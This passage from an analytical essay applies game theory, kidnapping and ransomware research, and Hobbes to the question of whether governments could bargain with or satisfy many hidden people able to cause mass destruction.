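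Their model assumes that the parties could get by peaceful agreement whatever they would get from a conflict, so their reservation values never add up to more than the total. An attack meant to cause mass destruction may not fit this assumption, because the attacker's gain need not come from the prize. Suppose one side in the $100 example loses nothing by fighting and gets satisfaction it values at $50. War is then worth $100 to that side. The other side's reservation value is still $30, so the claims add up to $130, and there is no bargaining range even with only two parties.

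One holder like this is enough to rule out a deal that includes everyone, and a large enough group will almost certainly include one. This serious obstacle comes from premise 2 and has little to do with bargaining itself.

Most holders would probably accept very little in return for giving up the means to destroy a city, since someone who would be horrified to see one destroyed loses nothing by giving them up. What millions of people would accept might therefore fit easily within the total available, but each of them would still have a reason to ask for more.

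### When everyone has to agree

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a group facing a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes, and knowing one person's value doesn't help predict another's. Yes is efficient when the total gains exceed the total losses, so the people who gain could compensate the people who lose. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the chance that the group reaches an efficient yes goes to zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which everyone knows that yes is efficient and the chance still goes to zero.

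Suppose that every holder would give up the weapon in return for a payment. A holder who would accept a small payment has an incentive to say they need a large one. In a small group this is risky, because one exaggerated claim might make the whole deal fail. In a large group a single claim hardly affects the outcome, so there is almost no risk in exaggerating. The only way to get honest answers from a large group is to pay nearly everyone as much as the most demanding holders would need, and there isn't enough money for that.

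For example, suppose each holder needs a payment of either 0.04 or 0.14, with equal probability, and only the holder knows which. The deal makes 0.1 per holder available, or 100 for 1,000 holders. They need 0.09 each on average, so with a large group there is almost always enough. But if all 1,000 claim to need 0.14, their claims total 140, which is more than the 100 available.

A more ingenious scheme could make the deal less likely to go through when more people claim the higher figure. Let L be the chance of a deal when a particular holder claims to need 0.04, and H the chance when the same holder claims to need 0.14. Any voluntary scheme then has to meet these requirements:

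- Holders who really need 0.14 must expect to receive at least 0.14 × H, or they will refuse to take part.
- Holders who need only 0.04 could lie and expect a profit of 0.10 × H. To make honesty pay as well, the scheme must give them at least 0.04 × L + 0.10 × H.
- Half of the holders are of each kind, so the average payment is at least 0.02 × L + 0.12 × H. The money available per holder averages 0.05 × L + 0.05 × H.

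The payments fit the budget only if H is at most three-sevenths of L, so a holder's claim to the higher figure must reduce the chance of a deal by more than half. Each of two holders can easily have that much influence, but one holder among 1,000 can have it only under a scheme that almost never produces a deal.

| Holders | Chance that there is enough money to meet everyone's true needs | Highest chance of a deal under any voluntary scheme |
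|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | about 63% |
| 10 | about 83% | about 24% |
| 100 | about 98% | less than 0.01% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | practically zero |

As the group grows, a deal becomes more and more certain to be worthwhile and less and less likely to happen.

The result in this example depends on the budget. If the deal provided 0.14 per holder, everyone could receive that amount, nobody would need to reveal anything, and the number of holders wouldn't matter. A general offer made to everyone without negotiation works on this principle. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the theorem holds only under certain conditions on the cost per person and on how people's values are distributed. A related model in *Strength in Numbers* (2021) allows the total cost to grow with the group. Even in that model, an efficient scheme can't make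 honesty everyone's best strategy, leave nobody worse off and balance its budget on average.

### Coalitions and the garbage game

If all the holders knew one another's reservation values, exaggeration would stop being a problem. But some of them might still do better by making a smaller deal among themselves at the expense of the rest. *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik, 1969) introduced a game in which such deals can undermine any agreement.

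Suppose each player has a bag of garbage and must dump it in someone's yard. Players who form a coalition dump their bags on the outsiders, and the outsiders dump theirs on the coalition. If everyone joins, there are no outsiders, and the players are left with all the bags. Coalition members can pay one another to even out the burden. Game theorists call an agreement stable if no coalition could do better by breaking away, and they call the set of stable agreements the core. Shapley and Shubik showed that the core of this game is empty with more than two players.

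Three or more players cannot reach a stable agreement. The proof starts with n players and n bags. A coalition of n − 1 players would receive only one bag, from the player left out. A stable agreement must therefore leave every group of n − 1 players with at most one bag between them, or that group would break away. There are n such groups, so their burdens can add up to at most n bags. But each player belongs to n − 1 of these groups, so the total counts every bag n − 1 times and equals n × (n − 1). This is no more than n only if n is two or less. With two players, an agreement in which each has one bag is stable.

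With three players, A, B and C, the agreements can break down in a cycle. The table shows each player's burden in bags, after any payments within the coalition.

| Agreement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share the bags equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B join against C | ½ | ½ | 2 |
| C wins B over, and they join against A | 2 | ¼ | ¾ |
| A wins C over, and they join against B | ½ | 2 | ½ |
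| B wins A over, and they join against C | ¼ | ¾ | 2 |

At every step, both members of the new coalition are better off than before. In the last row, C has two bags again and can make B a better offer, so the cycle continues.

Ordinary business deals can have the same problem. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) describes two factories whose smoke raises a laundry's costs. Without a deal, the factories earn 3,000 and 8,000 and the laundry earns 24,000. All three together could earn 40,000, the highest possible total. Suppose they agree that the factories will get 5,000 and 10,000 and the laundry 25,000. The first factory and the laundry can earn 31,000 as a pair, so they could leave the deal and each take 500 more. However the three split the 40,000, some pair could earn more by leaving.

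Binding contracts can stop the cycle. Guzzini and Palestrini show that reputation can too, if breaking agreements makes it hard enough to find partners later. States and firms have reputations to protect, but an anonymous holder has almost none. Guzzini and Palestrini also describe an earlier result, by the economists who devised the factory example, that the core is even more likely to be empty if the cost of negotiating rises steeply enough with the number of participants.

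### How well the models fit

When the core is empty, then for any agreement, some group could gain by leaving, provided its members can find one another, agree on terms and trust each other. Agreements may still be made and kept, because those conditions can be hard to meet. Hidden holders would find all three difficult, so the isolation that makes it hard to reach an agreement with them would also make it hard for them to leave one as a group.

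The game's rules also matter a good deal. In *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads*, Abe studies a related model in which players choose exactly where to dump, cannot compensate one another, and break away only if they would gain no matter how the others responded. In this model, stable outcomes always exist. If the bags are equal, one stable outcome is for everyone to keep their own garbage, because two players who ganged up on the third could not be sure that both would gain. The third might dump a whole bag on one of them. Another stable outcome is for everyone else to dump on the player with the smallest bag, who has the least power to hit back.

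Garbage is also an imperfect stand-in for a weapon. Anyone benefits from dumping a bag because it gets rid of the garbage, but most people gain nothing from destroying a city. The game fits groups that would use threats to push burdens onto others much better than it fits a loner who wants revenge. It also assumes that nobody can keep other people's garbage out, though Nakayama examines a version in which a coalition can pay to do so, which would correspond to investing in defenses against weapons.

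Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem is closer to premise 3, since it concerns voluntary deals among many people with private information. It assumes that a single refusal cancels the deal and that everyone then stays where they were. Both assumptions are questionable in this setting. A government that failed to reach terms with one holder could still make deals with the others, and the person who refused could attack or the police could arrest them.

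The other assumption is that nobody can compel anyone to take part. Governments often do compel people, as when they collect taxes without each taxpayer's consent or ban weapons without buying out every owner. If participation is compulsory, a large group is less of an obstacle, because nobody can hold out for a better price. But a government can only compel holders it can find, so dropping the assumption of voluntary consent leads away from bargaining and towards preventive policing, one of the options in premise 4.

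A deal may also succeed without everyone. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups that need only a certain fraction of their members to take part. As such a group grows, its chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction falls. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) finds that when people can wait to see what others do, a large group succeeds either at once or never.

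With weapons, the fraction of holders who must keep to their deals rises as the group grows. If civilization could survive 100 attacks but not more, 90% of holders would have to keep to their deals in a group of 1,000, and 99.99% in a group of a million. If a single attack would be fatal, every holder would have to cooperate, whatever the size of the group.

Deals with only some of the holders would still reduce the danger, though perhaps not by much. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a million holders and p at one in a million, 99% accept deals that hold. If the people who refuse are a random sample, the chance of at least one attempt in a year falls from 63% to about 1%, because only 10,000 holders remain. But they are unlikely to be a random sample, because the people keenest to attack have the least reason to accept. If all of the risk came from the 1% who refused, the deals would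 not reduce it at all.

The models therefore prove less than premise 3 claims. They show that trying to reach voluntary deals with every one of many holders will almost certainly fail if the holders' needs are private and there isn't enough to pay everyone what the most demanding would want. If a single use of the weapon could devastate civilization, premise 3 doesn't have to establish more than this for the argument to work. With easy nukes, devastation would take hundreds of attacks, so deals with most of the holders could still prevent it if they included enough of the dangerous ones. No theorem here rules that out.

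## Why paying people who threaten produces more threats

A government could find the most dangerous holders by waiting for threats and paying each person who makes one. The theorems about large groups assume a fixed number of parties, but under this policy the number depends on the payments.

### How payment draws people in

Suppose people learn that a government has paid $1 million to someone who threatened to destroy a city. Some of the next threats will come from people who have no weapon, since a threatening letter is easy to write. If the government insists on proof of a weapon before it pays, anyone who wants the money has a reason to get one.

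Someone who gives up a real bomb in exchange for payment still knows how to make another and can demand more, whereas a kidnapper who releases a hostage no longer has the hostage. Even if everyone who was paid kept the bargain for life, new people would keep learning how to make the weapon, and the earlier payments would not bind them.

Even a small chance of payment can make threats profitable. For someone who cares only about money, a threat is worth making if the payment multiplied by the chance of receiving it is greater than the cost of making the threat, including the risk of punishment. If a threat costs $1,000 and the payment is $1 million, a government that refuses 99% of threats still leaves an expected profit of $9,000 on each one. It would have to refuse more than 99.9% to make threats unprofitable.

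A fixed budget would eventually stop more people from making threats, but only after many had done so. Suppose the government makes at most 100 payments of $1 million a year, and c is $1,000. Each threat's chance of payment falls as the number of threats grows. At 100,000 threats a year, the expected payment is only $1,000, so nobody else gains by joining. In general, the number of threats approaches the budget divided by c. Raising c to $50,000 would cut the number to 2,000. But if most of the $50,000 is the cost of getting a real weapon, the government would face 2,000 new weapon holders instead of 100,000 mostly empty threats. The new holders add to N, and some might later use the weapon out of anger or by accident.

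Most people would not threaten a city for any sum, so their c is effectively infinite. The model still applies if only a small minority would do it, and even one person in 100,000 would be 80,000 people worldwide.

The payments could also be very large. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapts the economist Reinhard Selten's model of kidnapping to ransomware, the software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminal names a price and the victim may offer less, but the lower the offer, the more likely the criminal is to destroy the files in anger. Let *W* be what the files are worth to the victim, and *a* the chance of destruction if the victim offers nothing. When the criminal has almost no chance of getting caught, the most profitable demand is *W* × *a* / (1 + *a*), and the victim pays it in full. If *a* is zero, the ransom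 is zero, because a criminal who never gets angry would accept any offer. If the files are worth $9,000 and *a* is one half, the ransom is $3,000.

If the threat is to a city valued at $1 trillion instead of the files, the formula gives a ransom of about $1 billion even when officials think there is only one chance in 1,000 that the claimant would destroy it. A government that considered only this threat, and ignored the people watching, could therefore pay that much to someone it thought was almost certainly bluffing.

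### Refusing the first claimant

A government that expects more threats has a reason to refuse to pay the first person who makes one. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) explains that economists have studied this mostly through the example of a monopolist and its would-be competitors. The monopolist stays in the market for a long time and faces a sequence of newcomers, each of which can see how it treated the earlier ones.

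In Selten's chain-store game of 1978, a chain has shops in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 and the competitor earns 1 elsewhere. If the competitor opens, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. In the last town, there are no later competitors to scare off, so the chain will share. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not scare the last competitor, and the chain should share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he thought a sensible owner would fight early on, as he would have himself.

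In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered a solution in which the competitors slightly suspect that the chain always fights. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because sharing even once would prove that it doesn't always fight. The same reasoning applies to a government facing a line of people who might threaten it. Suppose each person would gain as much from payment as they would lose from a refusal, and each thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the government never pays. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, nobody before the last nine people in the line makes a threat, whether the line has 20 people or 20 million.

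Having many possible claimants therefore gives the government a reason to refuse, as well as making a deal harder to reach. This result holds only if everyone can see how the government treated earlier claimants, and if refusing does the government fairly little harm. In Kreps and Wilson's version, an established firm loses less by fighting a newcomer instead of giving in than it gains when one newcomer stays away.

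Barbara Walter's *Building Reputation* (2006) tested the idea with data on all separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. It examined governments that face several ethnic groups, any of which might demand independence or self-rule. Governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a challenger when the country had many ethnic groups and when the land that might later be disputed was valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were also significantly less likely to face a second or third. Her later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, interprets Indonesia's wars against East Timor and Aceh as a signal to the country's other minorities that they would suffer if they tried to secede.

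Studies disagree on whether conceding to one group encourages others to fight. *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, by Bormann and Savun, lists three that cast doubt on the idea, including one that found ethnic groups no more likely to fight after nearby groups had won concessions. Bormann and Savun's own data cover 723 ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. When a government granted self-rule to a group that had fought for it, other groups with neither self-rule nor a share of central power became more likely to start a war. Their chance of doing so rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, but the effect had almost disappeared after ten years. Self-rule granted without fighting showed no such effect, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

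Bormann and Savun illustrate the difference with India. In the 1950s Nehru's government made concessions on regional self-rule only to moderates who rejected violence. More groups then asked for self-rule, but they did not take up arms. From the late 1960s Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists, and violent movements spread across several northeastern states. In 1989 a rebel leader from the Bodo people justified violence by pointing to three armed groups that had already won agreements.

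If this is right, a concession does the most damage when it rewards force, which is a reason to give people a share whether or not they threaten anything. But the evidence is about ethnic groups, which are few and publicly known, unlike millions of people who could each cause mass destruction. A government that refuses one group may also be strong, and its strength would deter the others anyway.

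### Kidnappers and the promise never to pay

Refusing a kidnapper is harder, because the hostage may die. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit in advance to refusing. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely a kidnapping is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attempt one. If they succeed in taking hostages, the government either gives in or refuses.

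The usual argument for refusing terrorists' demands is that terrorists who know they will get nothing have no reason to take hostages. In *Terrorism & game theory*, Sandler and Arce (2003) explain that this depends on four conditions, all of which they consider doubtful in practice. The terrorists must believe the promise to refuse. The government must know beforehand what it would lose by refusing. The terrorists must gain only from concessions, not from publicity or martyrdom. And the government must spend enough on protection to make kidnappings fail.

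The second condition is especially hard to meet because a government makes its promise before it knows who the hostages will be. If they matter enough, giving in will look better than keeping the promise. Israel had a policy of not negotiating, yet it was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in May 1974. The Reagan administration had a similar policy but traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. Lapan and Sandler propose penalizing or outlawing breaches of the promise, for example through a constitutional amendment.

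Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated how much concessions increase kidnappings. They divided countries into three groups by how often each country gave in, and used a statistical model that allows the underlying rate of kidnappings to shift at certain dates. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. In a university press release by Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler sums this up as trading one hostage for approximately one more.

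New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and its number of hostages. The think tank counted at least 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage abroad since 2001. The United States, which refuses to pay, had 225, the most of any country. Italy had 148, France 143 and Britain, which also refuses, 137. New America attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

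These totals are not adjusted for how many citizens of each country live or travel in dangerous places, so they could easily hide an effect as large as the one Brandt and colleagues report. I would give more weight to their study because it follows kidnappings over time. But a worsening war could produce both more ransoms and more kidnappings, so I wouldn't treat 87% as a firm number.

The two sources agree that refusing to pay ransoms does not make a country's citizens safe from kidnapping, and New America finds that refusing makes things much worse for those already taken. Jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of British hostages and 25% of American ones.

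### When one refusal could cost a city

Whether refusing to pay is worthwhile depends on how much harm a rejected claimant might do. Suppose one rejected claimant in 100 carries out the threat. If the threatened loss is $10 million, refusing costs $100,000 on average, much less than a $1 million payment. If the threatened loss is a city worth $1 trillion, refusing costs $10 billion on average. Refusing would then have to save the government 10,000 payments of $1 million to break even.

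With millions of possible claimants, refusing might pass even this test. But the government would have to keep its promise to refuse when a particular city was at stake, which is when Lapan and Sandler's model predicts it would give in. Claimants can foresee this, so the promise would deter fewer of them. Kreps and Wilson's result doesn't solve this problem, because the harm from refusing is no longer small compared with the benefit of deterring one claimant. If a single use of the weapon could devastate civilization, a reputation for firmness is worth very little, since there may be no later claimants to deter.

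None of this makes paying safe, because payment would still attract bluffers and new holders.

### Why ransomware victims can bargain

Ransomware is the strongest counterexample to the claim that nobody can bargain with many hidden attackers. Victims regularly negotiate, and many of the deals hold, even though the attackers are numerous and mostly anonymous. Cartwright and colleagues note that almost anyone can commit the crime without technical skill, because criminals can rent the software.

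Estimates of how many victims pay vary by source. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* cites a rate of 23% for the third quarter of 2025 from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the rate among the company's clients had fallen to a new low by the second quarter of 2026. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites rates from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis of 78.9% in 2022, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. The security company Sophos (2026) found a much higher rate of 48%, close to its four-year average, but it counted only victims whose data the criminals had encrypted.

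Attacks have not become less frequent as more victims have refused to pay. According to Chainalysis, criminals claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in the previous year, but their total income hardly changed, so income per claimed attack fell by about a third. The entry model can explain this if attacks are cheap enough to remain profitable at the lower income. Criminals can also demand less to improve their chances of being paid. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the Akira group attacks many mid-sized companies cheaply, generally demands less and gets paid more often than average.

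Cheap attacks are also hard to deter with better defenses. In Cartwright and colleagues' model of deterrence, if a successful attack brings in $60,000 and a failed one costs the criminal $10, attacking is worthwhile until defenses stop all but about one attempt in 6,000. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that everyone faces the threat as long as some victims pay.

A victim who pays helps fund attacks on others but has little reason to care about that. A government dealing with hostage-takers has more reason to care, because it will face the next demand too. Banning payments is one way to make victims act as if they would also face the next demand. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms. Such a ban would cover some of the victims most likely to pay. Sophos found that 72% of the local and state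 government organizations in its survey had paid, the highest share of any sector. A ban would also make refusals easier to believe, much like Lapan and Sandler's constitutional amendment, although a government might still make an exception if an attack shut down a hospital.

Bargaining survives in this market partly because the criminals want future victims to pay. Cartwright and Cartwright model a criminal who attacks one victim after another and decides each time whether to return the files of those who pay. Returning them takes some effort, so a criminal with no reputation to protect would keep the money and do nothing. But if nobody pays after one broken deal, returning files is profitable even for a very impatient criminal. In one of their examples, it is profitable for a criminal who values income from the next victim only a few percent as much as income from the present one.

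This works only if victims can tell criminals apart. If they can't, a criminal who keeps a deal hardly improves its own reputation, because the credit is spread across all criminals. No criminal then gains by keeping a deal, and victims have no reason to pay. Ransomware groups use names, and some have run "customer service" departments to help victims recover their files. A holder who threatens a city and wants to avoid arrest would find it much harder to build a record of kept promises. Even in ransomware, attackers without a group are now common. "Lone wolf" was the largest category in Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, at 17%.

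A victim who pays for a key soon learns whether it unlocks the files, but one who pays criminals to delete stolen data can never check that no copy remains. When police from several countries took down the LockBit group in February 2024, they found data it had promised to delete. After criminals stole customer records from the software company Klue in June 2026, someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate group turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* quotes Coveware's verdict that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility". Only 15% of Coveware's clients paid in cases of data theft alone in the second quarter of 2026. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* presents a model in which attackers who can sell the data elsewhere have less need of a good reputation. Paying someone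 to forget how to build a weapon would have the same problem as paying for deletion, because nobody could verify that they had forgotten.

Above all, the harm from ransomware is limited and often reversible. Victims with backups can restore their files without paying, and Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of recovery, excluding any ransom, at $1.7 million. Society can therefore withstand many failed negotiations over ransomware. If 1,000 people each threatened to destroy a city and governments refused to pay 77% of them, the share of Coveware's cases that ended without payment in late 2025, 770 people would be refused. If only one in 100 of them carried out the threat, about eight cities would be destroyed.

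## Satisfying nearly everyone

Giving in to people who make threats encourages more threats, and refusing may lead to the destruction of a city. A general offer is meant to avoid both problems by giving everyone the same terms, which are good enough that hardly anyone would want a catastrophe.

### Equality and the power to kill

The idea that people deserve equal terms because any of them can kill is old. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that differences in strength and intelligence matter less than they seem, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining with others. He had reasoned in an earlier work, translated as *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen*, that people are equals if they can do equal things to one another, and that killing is the greatest thing anyone can do to another.

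Hobbes thought this equality would lead to conflict, because people with equal abilities have equal hopes. Two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has a reason to strike first. His remedy begins with what he calls the second law of nature. Everyone should give up the right to do whatever they like, provided that others do the same, and be content with as much liberty against other people as they would allow other people against themselves. These terms are the same for everyone, so being more dangerous doesn't get anyone better ones.

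According to Hobbes, people are inclined to accept such terms because they fear death, want the things a comfortable life needs, and hope to get them by working. A general offer relies on the same feelings. But Hobbes also thought that nothing is easier to break than a person's word, so the agreement needs a government strong enough to enforce it.

Hobbes saw that states are in a different position from individuals. Kings face one another like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies on their frontiers, and no power stands above them. Yet their rivalry doesn't cause the misery that lawless individuals would suffer, because each king protects the work of his own subjects. Hobbes was comparing a few rulers with many people who could each kill one person at a time, not with people who could each kill a whole city.

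### Destruction and taxes

In *Power and Taxes*, Kurz and Aumann (1977) used the power to destroy to explain how a democracy might set its taxes. In their model, any majority can vote to take everything the minority earns. But as Osborne (1984) explains in *Why Do Some Goods Bear Higher Taxes than Others?*, members of the minority have a basic right to destroy what they have before the majority takes it, for example by going on strike. Each group announces what it would do if the talks failed, and these threats determine the compromise they negotiate, though nobody carries them out.

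The model uses a standard measure of bargaining power, the Shapley value. Imagine people joining a group one at a time in random order. Each person's share is what they add to the group when they join, averaged over all the possible orders. The result is easy to work out if an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone:

- A group with less than half of the voters is worth nothing, because it would destroy its income to keep the majority from taking it.
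- A group with more than half is worth the income of its members.
- Each person joins after the halfway point half of the time, and then adds their own income. On average, this earns them half of what they make.
- The other half of society's income comes from the moment when the group becomes a majority. Everyone is equally likely to be the person who tips it over, so they share this half equally.

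The compromise is therefore a 50% tax, with the revenue split equally. If the average income is $40,000, someone who earns $100,000 ends up with $70,000 and someone who earns nothing gets $20,000. The marginal rate can be higher if people have other attitudes to money, but in Kurz and Aumann's model it is never below 50%.

Osborne added land, which its owners cannot destroy. A majority can always seize and farm it, so landowners have little to threaten with, and the tax on land is always higher than the tax on labor. In the simple case above, people would share the value of the land equally. Osborne also found that taxes are lower when imposing them requires more than a bare majority.

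In the extreme case where any single person could destroy everything, Hobbes's equal power to kill leads to equal incomes under the same method. A group would be worth nothing until the last person joined, because one outsider could ruin it. Everyone is equally likely to be last, so everyone gets an equal share.

That result applies to people who know one another's powers and can settle on a single agreement. Millions of people with hidden means of destruction can't negotiate this way. In Kurz and Aumann's model, people also destroy only what belongs to them, so anyone who carries out a threat loses their own property. Someone who bombs a distant city might lose much less. Still, the model shows that a society can take everyone's power to destroy into account through general rules, such as a tax schedule, without separate deals.

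### What a general offer avoids

A government making a general offer does not need to know who the holders are or how little each of them would accept. It also does not have to check whether a weapon is real, or whether someone who has sold one will build another.

A general offer also gives nobody a reason to make a threat. Someone who threatens a city gets the same share as a neighbor who doesn't, so they gain nothing by making the threat or by acquiring a weapon to make it believable. This holds only if the government doesn't improve the offer in response to threats. If it raised everyone's share each time a group threatened an attack, a movement could use threats to win more for all its supporters.

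The main drawback is the cost. Paying $1,000 a year to each of the world's 8 billion people would take $8 trillion a year. If this satisfied half of the 8,000 people who, on Bostrom's guess, would be willing to use such a weapon, it would cost $2 billion a year for each person satisfied. That looks extravagant as a security measure alone, but almost all of the money would go to people who were never dangerous, and they would benefit from it too.

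### How many people it would have to satisfy

An offer that satisfied 90% of those 8,000 people would leave 800 unsatisfied, and one that satisfied 99.9% would leave eight. If a single attacker could devastate civilization, even satisfying 7,999 of them would not be enough. The government could not concentrate on the 8,000, because it wouldn't know who they were. It would also have to keep succeeding as more people became willing to attack.

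Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. The reduction depends heavily on how many people the weapon lets each attacker kill. He considers a technology for which that number could be anywhere from a million to everyone, a range of about 3.9 powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers doubles the number of people each must kill to devastate civilization, an increase of about 0.3 powers of ten. Halving therefore makes a difference in about 0.3 / 3.9, or 8%, of the range.

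The table shows this calculation for different numbers of attackers. It uses Bostrom's threshold for devastation, about 1.2 billion deaths, and assumes that every attacker succeeds and that their victims don't overlap.

| Successful attackers | Deaths per attacker needed for devastation | Share of the range in which civilization is devastated |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 300,000 | 100% |
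| 1,200 | 1 million | 100% |
| 600 | 2 million | 92% |
| 100 | 12 million | 72% |
| 10 | 120 million | 47% |
| 1 | 1.2 billion | 21% |

If all 8,000 would succeed, halving their number doesn't reduce the risk by this measure. A general offer would have to satisfy 85% of them, leaving 1,200, before the chance of devastation began to fall. If only one in ten would succeed, halving cuts the number of successful attackers from 800 to 400 and reduces the risk by about 8%. The choice of range doesn't matter much. If it began at 1,000 deaths per attacker instead of a million, halving 8,000 successful attackers would reduce the risk by about 6%.

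Deep cuts would reduce the risk much more. Lowering the number of successful attackers from 1,200 to ten would more than halve it. Bostrom thinks only radically re-engineering human nature worldwide could shrink the residual enough to greatly reduce the risk. He allows that making many people slightly more benevolent might help indirectly, by improving cooperation and making it easier for society to support stronger governance.

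His estimate also counts only whether devastation happens, not how bad it is. Smaller reductions are worthwhile partly because they can make devastation less severe. If each attacker killed a million people, 8,000 attackers could kill everyone and 4,000 could kill half the world. Both outcomes count as devastation, but 4 billion more people would survive the second.

The estimate also leaves out time. In the earlier example with a million holders, halving p would extend the time until the chance of an attempt reaches 50% from about eight months to about 17 months, which might be long enough to find a defense. In his reply to Bostrom, Ćirković similarly argues that winning back even some potential attackers would be very helpful because it would gain time. He adds that even a Type-1 vulnerability probably requires some minimum number of attackers.

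A general offer works best when devastation would require many attackers. Suppose 150 people would each successfully use a weapon once, killing 12 million people each time. An offer that reduced their number to 75 would keep the death toll below Bostrom's threshold, though 900 million people would still die.

It also works better while there are few holders. If p is one in a million, halving it roughly halves the yearly chance of an attempt by any of 10,000 holders, but leaves that chance practically unchanged with 100 million. Bostrom points out that a new weapon might at first require special equipment and expertise, so for several years the only holders might be specialists in a particular kind of laboratory. He suggests screening applicants for those jobs more closely. Employers could also do far more for a few thousand specialists than any government could for billions of people, for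 example by giving them secure jobs, good medical care and a fair way to settle complaints.

### Demands that no offer can meet

Some holders would want incompatible things. If one threatens to attack unless a country bans abortion and another threatens to attack unless it stays legal, no offer can satisfy both. Suppose the 8,000 willing people all cared most about one such question and were split 60 to 40. Even the best offer would leave 3,200 of them dissatisfied.

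In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill consider how often groups with different values could all get most of what they want. They are fairly hopeful when the groups want different things. In one example, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, and a small minority wants as much well-being as possible in the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups can sometimes also share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

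Compromise can be harder between groups that care about the same thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both value worship above all but disagree about which god to worship. Each would probably gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no single act of worship would serve both gods. Many conflicts that lead to political violence are like this, since both sides want the same land or control over the same laws.

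A participant in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) describes a similar disagreement about the far future. Some people think a great future must keep recognizably human values, while others think it must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. The participant thinks the two sides may be able to compromise but is not sure.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also distinguish values that a small share of resources can almost fully satisfy from values that always call for more. They recommend satisfying the first kind, since that could take very little. They warn that this may get harder as people grow richer, because someone who already has everything a modest amount of money can buy may care mostly about things that require ever more of it. If so, economic growth alone would not satisfy everyone.

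Money is also no use to someone who wants something the majority has banned. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, gives the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit. Someone who values pleasure above all could see this as a ban on the best things money can buy. A general offer would therefore have to include freedoms as well as income. Many freedoms place little burden on the public, but a majority that disapproves of them may refuse to grant them.

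This work describes a distant future in which advanced AI could enforce contracts and make negotiation nearly effortless. AI can do neither today, so the work is better evidence about which values are compatible than about which deals people could make now.

Some people want no settlement at all. Hobbes noticed that certain people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others fight for glory, over what he called trifles, such as a word, a smile or a different opinion. An offer that treats everyone equally can't satisfy someone who wants others to look up to them, and it appeals even less to a nihilist who wants to destroy everything.

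A few people who want destruction for its own sake would be enough to make the offer fail. If they were just 1% of the 8,000, an offer that satisfied everyone else would still leave 80 people. If all 80 succeeded, they could devastate civilization in about 70% of the range in the table.

### Whether fear should decide anyone's share

Kurz and Aumann's model explains what people could get by using their power, but it doesn't show that they deserve it. The same method gives very unfair results when only a few people can destroy what others produce. If one person could ruin whatever any group without them produced, anyone else would add something to a group only by joining after that person, which happens half of the time. That person would end up with half of everyone else's income. If nine people each had this power, everyone else would keep only a tenth of what they earned.

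People who cannot threaten anyone, such as young children, the very ill and future generations, would do badly under any such rule. Such a rule would also reward people for becoming dangerous, so in the long run it would have the same effect as giving in to individual threateners.

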